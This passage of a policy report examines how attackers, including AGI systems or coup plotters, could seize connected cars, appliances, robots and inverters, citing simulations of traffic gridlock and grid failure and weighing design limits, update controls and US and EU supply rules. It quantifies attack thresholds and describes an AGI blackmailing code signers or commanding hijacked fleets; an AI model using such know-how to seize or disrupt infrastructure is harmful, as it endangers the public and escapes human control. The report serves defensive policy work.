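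The formula closely matched the simulations. It also matched recordings of real drivers' positions, collected for the US Department of Transportation, when the researchers treated randomly chosen cars as disabled.

To extend the formula from one road to a city, Vivek and colleagues applied it to a street map of Manhattan. They randomly marked each street as open or blocked, using the probability that the formula gives for its length and number of lanes, and measured how much of the street network stayed connected. Short streets are hard to block. At six stopped cars per kilometre per lane, the formula gives a two-lane street 100 metres long only about a one in ten chance of being blocked. Up to about ten stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small pieces of the network broke off. Near 13, the network fragmented, meaning that its largest connected piece had shrunk to about the size of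 the second largest. Access to hospitals and fire stations also fell sharply at that point. Above about 20, almost every road was blocked.

Thirteen cars per kilometre per lane is a little under a tenth of the roughly 143 that fit in bumper-to-bumper traffic, and about 30 per cent of the cars on the road in intermediate traffic. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each accounted for about a tenth of the vehicles registered in New York State. If an attacker disabled all the cars of one of these makers during rush hour, the study estimates that the probability of citywide disruption would be above 40 per cent, rising to above 95 per cent for two makers.

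These figures can be used to test a cap on connected cars. Suppose the cap limits cars with throttles that can be reprogrammed by radio to a fifth of all cars, and one attacker captures and stops them all. The number of stopped cars reaches 13 per kilometre per lane when traffic reaches 65 cars per kilometre per lane, less than half of bumper-to-bumper density. The cap would protect the city in light traffic but not in the worst of rush hour.

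Dividing the cars among separate networks works better in the model. If 20 networks each handled 5 per cent of the connected cars, an attacker who broke into one would have less than a 10 per cent chance of fragmenting the city. Even in bumper-to-bumper traffic, 5 per cent of the cars is only about seven per kilometre per lane. To do more, the attacker would have to break into several networks at once. That would be very hard for a small team of people, but perhaps less hard for someone who can run many copies of a skilled AI hacker. It would be hardly any harder than breaking into one network if all 20 ran the same software, because a single flaw could give access to them all.

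The estimates for single makers are probably too high for 2019, because they assume an attacker could remotely stop every car of a make, and many older cars have no remote connection. This overestimate will shrink as those cars leave the road. Vivek and colleagues also had no real attack to compare with their results. New York's accident records show at most about 30 accidents at once, far too few to test the threshold. The blocking formula describes only the first minutes, before anyone has pushed or towed a car away.

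### Appliances and the power grid

A power grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment. If demand suddenly rises, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value, 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. If it falls too far, safety devices disconnect the generators to protect them, which makes the shortage worse and can end in a blackout. Operators plan for this by forecasting demand, and they assume that millions of households won't all switch on their heaters in the same second.

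Soltan and colleagues simulated an attacker who switches on many hijacked appliances at once. In a small model of the western North American grid, a sudden 30 per cent rise in demand disconnected every generator. That rise takes about 90,000 air conditioners at 1,000 watts each, or 18,000 electric water heaters at 5,000 watts each. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a rise of only 1 per cent overloaded some power lines, whose failure overloaded others, until 263 lines had failed and 86 per cent of the load had lost power. That takes about 210,000 air conditioners, roughly a third as many machines as Mirai had captured. The attacker would need no inside knowledge of the grid and could try again if an attempt failed.

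Soltan and colleagues used an estimate that about 17.5 million North American homes had smart thermostats in 2018. If each thermostat controlled two air conditioners, someone who seized them all would control 35 gigawatts of demand, or 7 per cent of the winter peak in the United States. The study also considered attacks for profit. A 5 per cent rise in demand at peak hours could raise the cost of generating electricity by 20 per cent, which would benefit the company that owned the reserve power stations.

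A year later, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) replied that such attacks would do much less damage, because the earlier simulations had left out protections that real grids have. The most important is automatic *load shedding*. When the frequency falls below a set level, the grid cuts off selected groups of customers, sparing hospitals and other critical users, until supply and demand balance again. Huang and colleagues simulated a 15 per cent rise in demand on the same small model that Soltan and colleagues had used. Every generator disconnected without load shedding, but with it they all kept running and 15 per cent of the load lost power.

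They then simulated a real regional grid in North America with more than 5,000 *buses*, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. They agreed with its operator not to name the grid.

| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent rise | About 820,000 | Frequency dips slightly and no protection activates |
| 10 per cent rise | About 8 million | 5 per cent of the load loses power and the grid stabilises |
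| 30 per cent rise | About 24 million | Up to 25 per cent of the load loses power and the grid splits into separate islands |
| 30 per cent fall | About 24 million | 25 per cent of generation disconnects and the grid stabilises |

The first row contradicts the Polish result. Grid operators in North America must keep enough power in reserve to survive the sudden loss of any one large component. Texas always holds at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve, enough to cover the loss of nuclear units of that size, while 1 per cent of its peak demand is only about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues suspect that the Polish model did not meet this standard. They also object that the Polish simulation removed a line as soon as it was overloaded, whereas a real line sags and can often carry the extra current for a while. Both are good reasons to doubt the claim that 210,000 air conditioners could black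 out a country.

Their result for larger attacks is less reassuring than the paper's title suggests. In the 30 per cent case, millions of people would lose power, and the islands would be more vulnerable to further disruption. In one simulation, the attacker raised demand and then cut it sharply, and the frequency settled at about 61.7 hertz, close to the 61.8 hertz at which generators disconnect immediately. Generators also disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 hertz. Such disconnections need not have caused a blackout, since the grid survived losing a quarter of its generation in another run, but the simulation stopped too early to show what would have happened.

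Huang and colleagues also assumed that the protections work, though they acknowledge that some past blackouts happened because a misconfigured device failed to act. They spread the captured appliances evenly across the grid and left attacks on a single area for later work.

Lakshminarayana and colleagues, including one of the three *BlackIoT* researchers, accept that load shedding can prevent a large blackout after a single sudden change in demand. They consider an attack more severe if the attacker keeps adjusting demand in response to the grid's fluctuations. In their simulation of a test grid with six buses, a strong enough attack of this kind made the frequency unstable. This doesn't show whether a large grid with all its protections would fail too, but it suggests that the outcome depends on how precisely the attacker can control the appliances as well as on how many there are.

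Grid operators can also prepare without changing the appliances. A companion paper, *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018), describes how to run generators so that no line would be overloaded if an attacker changed demand by up to 8 per cent. On a test grid based on New England, this raised operating costs by at most 2 or 6 per cent, depending on the method. A society could therefore raise the number of appliances an attacker needs instead of limiting the number that people own.

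Solar inverters pose a similar danger, because switching off solar panels leaves the grid short of power, much as switching on heaters does. If each home inverter supplies 5 kilowatts at midday, about 540,000 of them would have to switch off together to use up the 2,700 megawatts that Texas holds in reserve. The same attack would have no effect at night. The danger also grows with the share of solar and wind power, because the spinning generators they replace help to steady the grid's frequency. Soltan and colleagues expect an attacker to strike when that share is highest. A loss of supply larger than the reserve would probably trigger load shedding before it caused a blackout, if the protections that Huang and colleagues modelled are in place.

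### From disruption to control

The traffic and grid studies measure disruption, which does not by itself give an attacker control and can even work against the attacker. Huang and colleagues note that load shedding cuts power to some of the captured air conditioners, which leaves the attacker with fewer devices to use. An AI system that depended on the public grid would endanger its own electricity supply, and human conspirators would lose the telephones and broadcasts they need to announce that they are in charge.

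Disruption would be more useful to conspirators who already had forces in place and only needed to delay loyal troops. According to Huang and colleagues, operators would need several days to restart the grid if all of it failed. A coup can succeed or fail in less time.

Holding up troops may take far fewer stopped cars than the threshold for a whole city. Vivek and colleagues found that 2,500 disabled cars spread across Manhattan left more than 95 per cent of its streets open on average. But in one random run, the same number blocked over 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. An attacker who knew where the cars were would not have to rely on chance, and could seal off a barracks or a ministry with far fewer than 2,500. Capping the number of vulnerable cars below the citywide threshold would therefore give little protection against such an attack.

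## Which design limits would make machines harder to seize?

An attacker who wants to use other people's machines has to reach them, change what they do, make them cause harm, and keep control until it is too late to respond. A design limit can interfere with any of these steps. Vermeer and colleagues list such limits in detail for mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones. They offer the list as examples, and several items on it work only in combination.

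### Limits on software, radio and strength

One limit would keep AGI out of the software that controls a robot. A delivery robot would run a narrower AI, trained to navigate and do its job, which could still find a way round an obstacle. This restricts what an attacker can do after getting in. Nobody can steer ten thousand hijacked robots by hand, but robots with an AGI on board could take a general order, such as blocking the roads to an airport, and work out the details themselves. Users would give up robots that can take on unfamiliar work. An attacker who can replace the software can also install an AGI, so the limit works only if the robot's computer is too weak to run one and no radio link lets an AGI in a data centre control the robot.

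A ban on wireless reception acts earlier, because an attacker cannot break in by radio if the robot receives no signals. Vermeer and colleagues allow an exception for an encrypted channel to an authorised human controller, and another for passengers' devices in a driverless car, if these have no link to the car's own systems. Owners would lose conveniences such as live traffic data and remote repair. An attacker who stole the authorised controller's key, or found a flaw in the receiver, could still get in through the permitted channel. The rest of the list would widen this exception by requiring receivers for human control, emergency shutdown, and "keep-away" signals around places such as refineries. A forged keep-away signal could clear security drones from a building an attacker wanted to enter.

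Robots could also be designed to accept new software only while standing still, plugged into an authorised charging station. This would make it harder to change what the machine does, and a bad update could not take effect in the middle of a job. The inconvenience is slight for a robot that docks every night, but the owner of a petrol car would have to visit a workshop for each update. The rule fails if the charging station fetches updates from the maker's server without an independent check. Whoever controls that server still controls the robots, and malicious software needs only a clock to wait for an agreed time. To prevent this, someone other than the maker has to check each update before the station passes it on.

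Limits on speed, range of motion and torque (the turning force of a motor) reduce the harm that a captured machine can do. Vermeer and colleagues suggest slower housekeeping robots, and elder-care robots whose grip is too weak to pinch the people they lift. A 60-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres a second hits a person with about 68 joules of energy. Halving the speed cuts this to 17 joules, because the energy rises with the square of the speed, but the user then waits longer for the work. The limit has to be part of the hardware, like the mechanical stop on a throttle. Even then, a weak robot can still do harm by opening a gas tap or leaving a parcel on a doorstep.

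### A shutdown signal in the wrong hands

A safe-shutdown receiver would let the authorities stop machines that an attacker had already captured. Vermeer and colleagues want a robot that is shutting down to put avoiding people first, avoiding critical infrastructure second, and going somewhere safe to wait for repair third. A robot in a crowded square can stand still, but a drone has to land, or crash where it will kill nobody. Shutting down this way requires working software, and the attacker controls the software in a captured machine. A receiver that only cut power to the motors would work on a captured drone, but the drone might fall on the crowd.

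In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose hardware that checks a set of rules before a drone, robot or other dangerous device acts. They consider adding parts that disable the device if someone tampers with it, but concede that an attacker could exploit those parts to put devices out of action (a denial-of-service attack).

The harm an attacker could do with a shutdown signal depends on the machine. Stopping every vacuum cleaner in a city would achieve little, but stopping a large share of its cars could block the streets. If all makes of car responded to the same signal, an attacker who had it could stop them without breaking into any. Plotters who held an army's shutdown signal could switch off the robots still under legitimate command.

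If a shutdown receiver connects only to the brakes or the motor's power supply, someone who steals its key can stop the machine but not steer it. Using a separate key for each city would limit how many machines a thief could stop with one key. The receiver could also require approval from several officials, which would make misuse harder but slow down a legitimate response. Shutdown receivers seem worthwhile in warehouse and household robots, which do little harm by standing still, but much harder to justify in cars on public roads.

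### Fewer abilities in each machine

Limits on strength are an example of *least functionality*, a principle Vermeer and colleagues take from cybersecurity, which holds that a machine should have only the hardware and software its task needs. A robot whose task doesn't involve handling objects would have no hands. Designers would choose motors no stronger than the job requires, leave out unnecessary sensors, and include only as much computing power as the software uses. A maker who wanted to add an ability would have to justify it to a regulator.

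Limiting a machine's computing power is less secure than limiting its body, because a computer too weak to run an AGI today might be able to run a more efficient one later.

Vermeer and colleagues also prefer specialised robots to general-purpose ones, because a hacked vacuum cleaner can do far less than a hacked humanoid. They would place few rules on specialised robots in most homes and offices, but would keep them out of military command centres and the Oval Office, where the risk of spying and sabotage outweighs the labour saved.

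Specialisation may mean more machines. Suppose a household replaces one humanoid with four specialised robots, each able to do a tenth as much harm. An intrusion that reaches all four can do 40 per cent as much harm as one that reaches the humanoid. If each robot has its own update channel, one intrusion can do only 10 per cent as much. The four robots cost more and take up more space, and the household no longer has a machine that could learn a new job.

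Preferring specialised robots offers less protection against the attack on Californian ports that Vermeer and colleagues imagine. Driverless vehicles, locomotives and drones carry out much of that attack. These machines are already specialised, and a lorry can carry explosives or block a motorway without hands.

### Different mechanisms instead of identical spares

The more alike machines are, the more of them an attacker can take at once. A hypothetical waterworks with two identical pumps illustrates Geer's objection to identical spares. If each pump breaks down at random on one day in 1,000, both break down on the same day only once in a million days. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker knows a flaw in their software, there is also a 1 per cent chance that the attacker can stop both, so the spare adds no protection against such an attack. If the second pump ran different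 software, with its own independent 1 per cent chance of a known flaw, the chance of losing both would fall to one in 10,000.

Running different programs across a fleet of robots makes it less likely that an attacker captures the whole fleet, but more likely that they capture part of it. If half the robots run one program and half run another, the chance of capturing all of them falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, while the chance of capturing at least some rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. The average share captured stays at 1 per cent. Diversity therefore helps if an attacker needs most of the fleet, but makes things worse if a few armed robots would be enough.

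Geer recommends dividing systems into segments to limit what an attacker can reach, though he accepts that they will lose some efficiency. He compares stopping a cascade of failures to stopping a forest fire, which requires a strip of cleared ground. For connected machines, a regulator could require operators to divide a fleet among separate networks that share no servers, passwords or administrators. In the Manhattan simulations, this division usually kept the city's streets connected after a single intrusion.

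Geer also thinks that no technology should hold a monopoly, just as no company should. A regulator could apply this by capping the share of machines that any one channel can update. A 5 per cent cap requires at least 20 channels. If attackers have an independent 1 per cent chance of breaching each channel in a given year, they have an 18 per cent chance of breaching at least one, but a less than 2 per cent chance of breaching two or more. The cap could backfire if it created small makers with poor security. If the chance of breaching each channel rose to 3 per cent, attackers would breach at least one in nearly half of all years, and the average loss would triple.

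The most dangerous machines could run different software in parallel. For instance, a driverless lorry might have three controllers, each with its own program, and move only when at least two of them agreed. If an attacker has an independent 1 per cent chance of capturing each controller, the chance of capturing two or more is about 0.03 per cent. The maker would have to write and maintain three programs instead of one.

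All these figures assume that flaws are independent, and that independence is hard to achieve. Geer warns that a single technology can be as broad as an internet standard. His example is the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre, which the leading chipmakers shared even though nobody had made them adopt a common design. Twenty carmakers that bought the same radio module could likewise share a flaw, and a cap based on brand would not account for the shared part.

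### The CrowdStrike failure

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows how fast one update channel can disable machines. CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for intrusions. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released a faulty file to Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Machines that did not connect during that time were not affected.

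Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, an average of about 109,000 a minute. Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed. Repairs began by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated methods only on 22 July. About 99 per cent of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July.

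CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between one part of the system, which was built to take 21 inputs, and another, which supplied 20. Tests missed this because they allowed any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to look it up. When the July file required a specific value there, the software read past the end of its list and crashed the whole computer. The program that checked new files also assumed 21 inputs, so it passed the file.

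CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file bypassed those safeguards because the company treated it as configuration data rather than code. A rule that required a wired connection only for "software" would leave the same gap. Vermeer and colleagues expect that attackers may be able to hijack future robots by sending malicious instructions, without installing new code.

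A cap on overall market share would not have helped either. The affected devices made up less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, and Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run many critical services. To prevent a repeat, a cap would have to apply within each service so that, for instance, one security supplier could not stop most of a country's hospitals.

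### Would cutting off remote updates leave flaws open?

The main objection to restricting remote updates is that software always has flaws, and slower updates give attackers longer to exploit them. Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, measured the risk from delaying updates using more than 350 campaigns by professional hacking groups between 2008 and 2020. They worked out whether firms on different update schedules would have been vulnerable to those attacks through five common Windows programs, including Office and Acrobat Reader.

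The odds of compromise were 4.9 times as high for firms that waited a month to install each update as for firms that updated at once, and 9.1 times as high for firms that waited three months. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so if a firm that updated at once had a 20 per cent chance of compromise, a firm that waited a month would have a chance of about 55 per cent. Attackers could still compromise firms that updated at once between 14 and 33 per cent of the time.

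The study by Di Tizio and colleagues is strong evidence against leaving connected machines unpatched for months, but weaker evidence against wired updates. In a survey the study used, only about a quarter of firms updated weekly, and most of the rest did so monthly. A robot that updated through a wired charging station every night would get fixes sooner than computers at most of these firms. The study also covers office computers, which handle documents from strangers all day. A robot that received no wireless messages would have fewer flaws that outsiders could reach. The worst design would accept messages from anywhere but require the machine to be taken to a workshop for software fixes. Restrictions on updates therefore make most sense alongside restrictions on the messages a machine can receive.

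Di Tizio and colleagues also found that a firm could install only the updates that fixed publicly known flaws, about 12 per cent of the total, without significantly changing its odds of compromise. A fleet on this schedule would receive far fewer updates that could cause an accident like CrowdStrike's. It would gain less protection against an attacker who had captured the update channel, since the attacker needs only one update and can label it a security fix.

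The main ways of updating deal with mistakes, attacks and known flaws differently.

| Way of updating | Mistake by the maker | Malicious update from the maker's server | Flaw that attackers already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| By radio, at once | Can reach every connected machine | Can reach every connected machine | Closes soonest |
| By wire | Spreads as machines dock | Spreads as machines dock, unless the station has an independent check | Closes at the next docking |
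| After a delay | Earlier users or testers may find it | Inspectors may find it before the delay ends | Stays open during the delay |
| In stages | Can stop at the first group | Gets through if it stays dormant | Stays open longest in the last group |
| With several approvals | Stops only if an approver's tests find it | Attacker must deceive or corrupt several approvers | Stays open until enough approvers sign |

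Wired updates limit the damage from a bad update because each machine receives it only when it docks. If a million robots dock once a day at evenly spread times, a bad update that the maker withdraws after 78 minutes reaches about 54,000 of them. The same update sent by radio could reach them all in that time.

Some software projects now defend against attack by waiting before they adopt new releases of outside code. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes these delays, called "cooldowns". Dependabot, a tool that keeps such code up to date, and several similar tools added them in 2025 and 2026. Many projects otherwise accept new releases automatically, which lets malicious ones spread quickly. A delay helps only if somebody examines the release in the meantime, so making every robot wait a week for updates that nobody checked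 would only postpone an attack.

Staged updates address the CrowdStrike problem. The maker sends an update to a small group, watches for trouble, and then sends it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1 per cent of the affected computers and taken the same 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since adopted staged updates for this kind of file and given customers more control over timing.

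*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and an Australian agency, recommends staged releases and an emergency stop. It also warns that attackers can study a newly released fix to find the flaw it repairs, then attack machines that still lack it. Makers therefore have to decide how quickly to send out urgent fixes. Staging is weaker against an attacker who controls the maker's server, because a malicious update can behave normally until every group has it. The attacker may also be able to skip the stages unless the machines themselves enforce them.

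Requiring several approvals is the measure best suited to countering an attack from inside the company. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so small groups with great power are obvious targets. They propose secure hardware that would allow changes to a device's rules only through a set procedure, such as a vote. Similarly, a robot could accept new software only if two of three parties signed it, perhaps the maker, an independent laboratory and a regulator. If an attacker had an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting each party, the chance of corrupting at least two would be about 0.03 per cent.

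Requiring several people to sign code would hinder a disloyal chief executive, and even a head of state if enough of the signers were independent. It would not help if the signers did not understand the code. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro would require a mathematical proof that the software obeys its rules, though they acknowledge that parts of their system do not yet exist. The signature requirement could start without these proofs.

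### Cost and inspection

Vermeer and colleagues concede that almost any comprehensive restriction would put economic competitiveness at risk, because strength, mobility and independence make a robot useful to both its owner and a hijacker. They think existing security practices could reduce much of the risk of hijacking if people applied them properly, and they reserve outright bans for extreme combinations, such as civilian robots with both weapons and AGI.

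They also doubt that inspectors could keep up with the number of robots. Some makers would ignore a ban, and others would follow its wording while evading its purpose. If each inspection took an hour, checking 10 million robots once a year would take about 5,600 full-time inspectors.

Inspecting a random sample of robots would take less work than inspecting all of them. If 1 per cent of a fleet of 10 million broke a rule, a sample of about 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 3,000 were illegal, the sample would have to be about 10,000 for the same chance. Sampling can therefore catch a manufacturer that cheats across a product line, but it could easily miss the small armed force that might matter most in a coup.

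Inspectors would also have to be able to recognise violations. At the factory, they can measure a gearbox's top speed or look for a forbidden radio, and they can approve one design instead of each machine separately. Software is harder to police this way because it can change after the inspection.

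## Which rules already keep connected equipment out of a market?

A regulator can keep every machine of a given model off the market by rejecting its design. Governments already do this with some connected equipment, mostly because they distrust particular foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones. Their rules restrict who may sell the machines but don't limit how many a buyer may own.

### A bus that its maker could stop

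In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older one from the Dutch maker VDL. Both were electric, and Ruter tested them underground to shield them from outside signals. It found that Yutong could connect to its bus over the mobile network to send software and diagnose faults, and that this access included the controls for the battery and power supply. In theory, the maker could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software this way. Ruter reported no misuse of Yutong's access.

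Ruter announced that it would set stricter security requirements for future purchases and use firewalls to keep control of the buses local. It also wanted to delay incoming signals so that its staff could examine updates before they reached the buses. The Danish transport agency Movia and the British transport ministry then looked into the Yutong buses in their own countries.

The test is good evidence that some ordinary buses already have a path from the radio to the power supply. It is weaker evidence about Chinese makers in particular, because the two buses differed in age and design as well as in their makers' nationality. If VDL added the same link to a new model, VDL or anyone who broke into its servers would have the same power over the bus. A buyer can respond by changing the link, as Ruter would with its firewalls, or by changing the supplier, as most of the American rules require.

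### The US rule on connected cars

The American rule for cars is *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It covers the system that lets a car communicate with the outside world and the system that drives the car without a person. The rule bans importing certain hardware for the communication system, and importing or selling cars with certain software for either system, if the hardware or software has defined connections to China or Russia. The law firm Covington's summary, *Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025), gives the aims as preventing data theft and remote manipulation by foreign adversaries.

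A carmaker under Chinese or Russian control faces a stricter rule. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Publishes Final Rule Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Connected Vehicles* (2025), it may not knowingly sell connected cars in the United States that contain the covered hardware or software, even if every part was designed elsewhere. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. For hardware without a model year, the ban starts on 1 January 2029.

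The bureau relies heavily on the industry's own paperwork to enforce the rule. JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech* explains that carmakers and hardware importers must file declarations of conformity every year, and the bureau can authorise transactions that the rule would otherwise prohibit. The bans cover only firms that act "knowingly", according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*, so a carmaker's liability may depend on what it knew about its suppliers' suppliers.

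This rule comes fairly close to addressing who controls the update channel, since it depends on where the software comes from and who owns the carmaker. But it covers only passenger vehicles, not city buses like the one Ruter tested. In January 2025 the bureau intended to propose a separate rule for commercial vehicles. The car rule also doesn't reduce the number of cars that an American maker can reprogram overnight.

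### The Covered List

Most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. Equipment on the FCC's *Covered List* can no longer get this approval. The first entries, in March 2021, covered equipment from particular firms such as Huawei and ZTE. Since December 2025 the list has also included entire categories of foreign-made machines, regardless of manufacturer.

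| Foreign-made equipment | Date added | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and their critical components | 22 December 2025 | Toy drones. Until 2028, also products on a list that the military has cleared and those that count as domestic |
| Consumer routers | 23 March 2026 | Routers with individual approval |
| Power inverters | 28 July 2026 | Inverters that don't feed the grid, or that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit |
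| Mobile robots | 28 July 2026 | Robots of 4.4 pounds or less, medical devices, fixed industrial arms |

The official reasons resemble the RAND researchers' hijacking scenarios. In a finding attached to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), the security agencies warned that foreign makers could disable the drones that American police and rescue services use, or coordinate swarms of privately owned drones. In the FCC's notice on robots and inverters (2026), the agencies warned that hostile actors could take control of robots remotely and that foreign firms could switch off inverters.

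According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the robot finding also cited an intrusion in which someone remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. If the intruder was an outsider rather than the maker, the case supports better security in all household robots. Banning foreign robots would then help only to the extent that American-made ones have fewer security flaws.

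The FCC has no discretion over what goes on its Covered List. When national security agencies find that equipment poses an unacceptable risk, the FCC must add it. The FCC received the finding on drones on 21 December 2025 and the findings on robots and inverters on 27 July 2026, and each time it updated the list the next day. Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) call the mechanism "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind" in *Tip of the Spear*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight. The hardware ban for cars is slower, taking about four years from publication to reach most vehicles. If the dangerous period in AI development is short, only a mechanism about as fast as the Covered List could take effect before it ends.

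The list affects new models quickly but equipment already in use only slowly. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops may keep importing and selling foreign robot and inverter models that the FCC had already approved, and owners may keep using theirs. The restrictions also do not affect federal government purchases, although a state's own robots matter most in a coup.

Old models can also keep receiving software updates. Without an exemption, FCC rules would have stopped makers from updating already approved robots and inverters. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows updates that reduce harm to consumers, including security fixes, until at least 1 January 2029. Given what Di Tizio and colleagues found about delayed updates, allowing them is probably safer, but it also lets foreign makers keep sending software to these devices.

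In October 2025, the FCC set up a process that allows it to stop the import and sale of models it had approved before they went on the list (Holland & Knight, 2025). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington research institute, wants broader measures because thousands of approved devices with parts from listed firms remain installed across the country.

### European rules on access and security

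In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament banned certain foreign manufacturers from remotely accessing the control systems of solar, wind and storage plants above 100 kilowatts. The ban covers manufacturers from countries that the national security strategy treats as threats, including China. It applied to new plants from 1 May 2025 and gave existing plants until 1 May 2026 to comply. An owner can keep a Chinese inverter if the manufacturer can no longer control it remotely.

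This rule limits connection only for some suppliers, but it also covers machines already in use, which the American rules mostly don't. Its main gap is the 100-kilowatt threshold, which excludes household systems. Together, 100,000 home inverters of 5 kilowatts each have a capacity of 500 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies the same rules to all makers, wherever they are based. It covers products with software whose normal use involves a data connection to a device or network, although cars and medical devices fall under other laws. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours of learning of it. From 11 December 2027, they also may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and must provide security fixes for at least five years, or for the product's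 expected life if that is shorter. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The act should make each machine harder to break into, but it keeps the update channel open. Automatic security updates must be on by default where they are suitable, and users must be able to opt out.

The European Commission moved closer to the American approach in January 2026, when it proposed a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act. The revision would let the EU designate high-risk suppliers from countries of concern and keep them out of key parts of critical sectors. The European Parliament and the member states must approve it before it can take effect.

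### Replacing a foreign fleet with a domestic one

Suppose a country has a million robots. One foreign maker controls the updates for 400,000 of them, and three domestic makers control 200,000 each. Each domestic maker has a 1 per cent chance per year of an attacker capturing its update channel. The chance that someone misuses the foreign maker's channel is higher, at 5 per cent, because its government can compel it. The expected number of robots captured each year is 5 per cent of 400,000 plus 1 per cent of 600,000, or 26,000.

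Suppose the country now bans the foreign maker, and the domestic firms replace all of that maker's robots in equal shares. The expected number falls to 1 per cent of a million, or 10,000. On these numbers, removing the most dangerous controller does more good than halving the whole fleet would have. But the country still has a million robots, and an attacker who breaks into one domestic firm now gets 333,000 of them instead of 200,000. If one domestic firm had taken all the foreign maker's customers, one intrusion could capture 600,000, more than the foreign maker ever controlled.

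The benefit depends entirely on the assumption that the foreign maker is riskier. If its channel also had a 1 per cent chance of misuse, the expected number would be 10,000 both before and after the ban. A ban on a firm that answers to a hostile government can therefore be well worthwhile, but a ban on every foreign firm is harder to justify. The Disruptive Competition Project, which shares its figures and position with a technology industry lobby, argues that equipment from a close ally does not raise the same concerns as equipment from an adversary. The lobby's members have money at stake, but the calculation above supports this distinction.

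Neither kind of ban restricts control by someone inside the country. In the coup scenarios of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, a wholly domestic fleet might even suit the plotters better than one that got some of its updates from abroad.

### What counts as connected, and as foreign

A limit on connected machines needs a legal definition of "connected", and a maker may design products to fall just outside it. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, sets out the American definition for robots. To meet it, a robot must move on the ground, sense its surroundings and operate at a distance from its human operator. It must also contain software that controls functions such as its movement, and a component that can connect to a wired or wireless network at 200 kilobits a second or more.

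That speed is a poor measure of danger. At 100 kilobits a second, half the threshold, a 100-megabyte update takes about two and a quarter hours, so a maker could still reprogram the robot overnight. An order to start moving might be 100 bytes, which would arrive in less than a hundredth of a second. Ordinary Wi-Fi is far faster than the threshold, so few robots will fall outside the rule by accident, but a maker who wanted to avoid it could fit a slow radio.

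The exclusions leave a larger gap, since neither rule covers driverless lorries. The robot rule leaves out connected vehicles of any weight, presumably because the Commerce Department regulates cars, but that department's rule covers only passenger vehicles. Lorries could carry the explosives in the RAND researchers' scenario of an attack on Californian ports.

The inverter rule shows how quickly a definition can need revising. The July version listed Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth "or other similar connection". Akin Gump's *Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices Added to FCC's Covered List* noted that an inverter with only a wired link might not be covered. In August the FCC (2026) published a new definition that includes wired links such as Ethernet. It also covers inverters designed to accept a communications component later, so a maker can no longer avoid the rule by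 selling the radio separately.

The same revision dropped inverters that cannot connect to the public grid from the rule, on the grounds that misusing them would have only local effects. This sensibly aims the limit at machines that could do widespread damage together. It also means a foreign maker can still sell a grid inverter that has no means of remote communication. The rule therefore limits connection as well as supply for foreign makers, while an American maker can connect as many inverters as it likes.

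"Foreign" is no easier to define. A robot counts as domestic if its maker assembles it in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components, a share that rises to 75 per cent in 2029. If the parts cost $10,000, just under $3,500 of that can be foreign, which is more than enough for an imported radio and main computer costing $500 together. The test doesn't consider who wrote the robot's software or who can change it, which is what matters to an attacker. The car rule is better on this point.

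A newer rule covers some of these parts. Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has refused to approve devices containing "logic-bearing components", such as chips, from firms on the Covered List, if it would refuse those firms approval for the finished device. According to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), the FCC used the rule nine days later to keep a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter off the market. Both contained a chip from HiSilicon, which Huawei owns.

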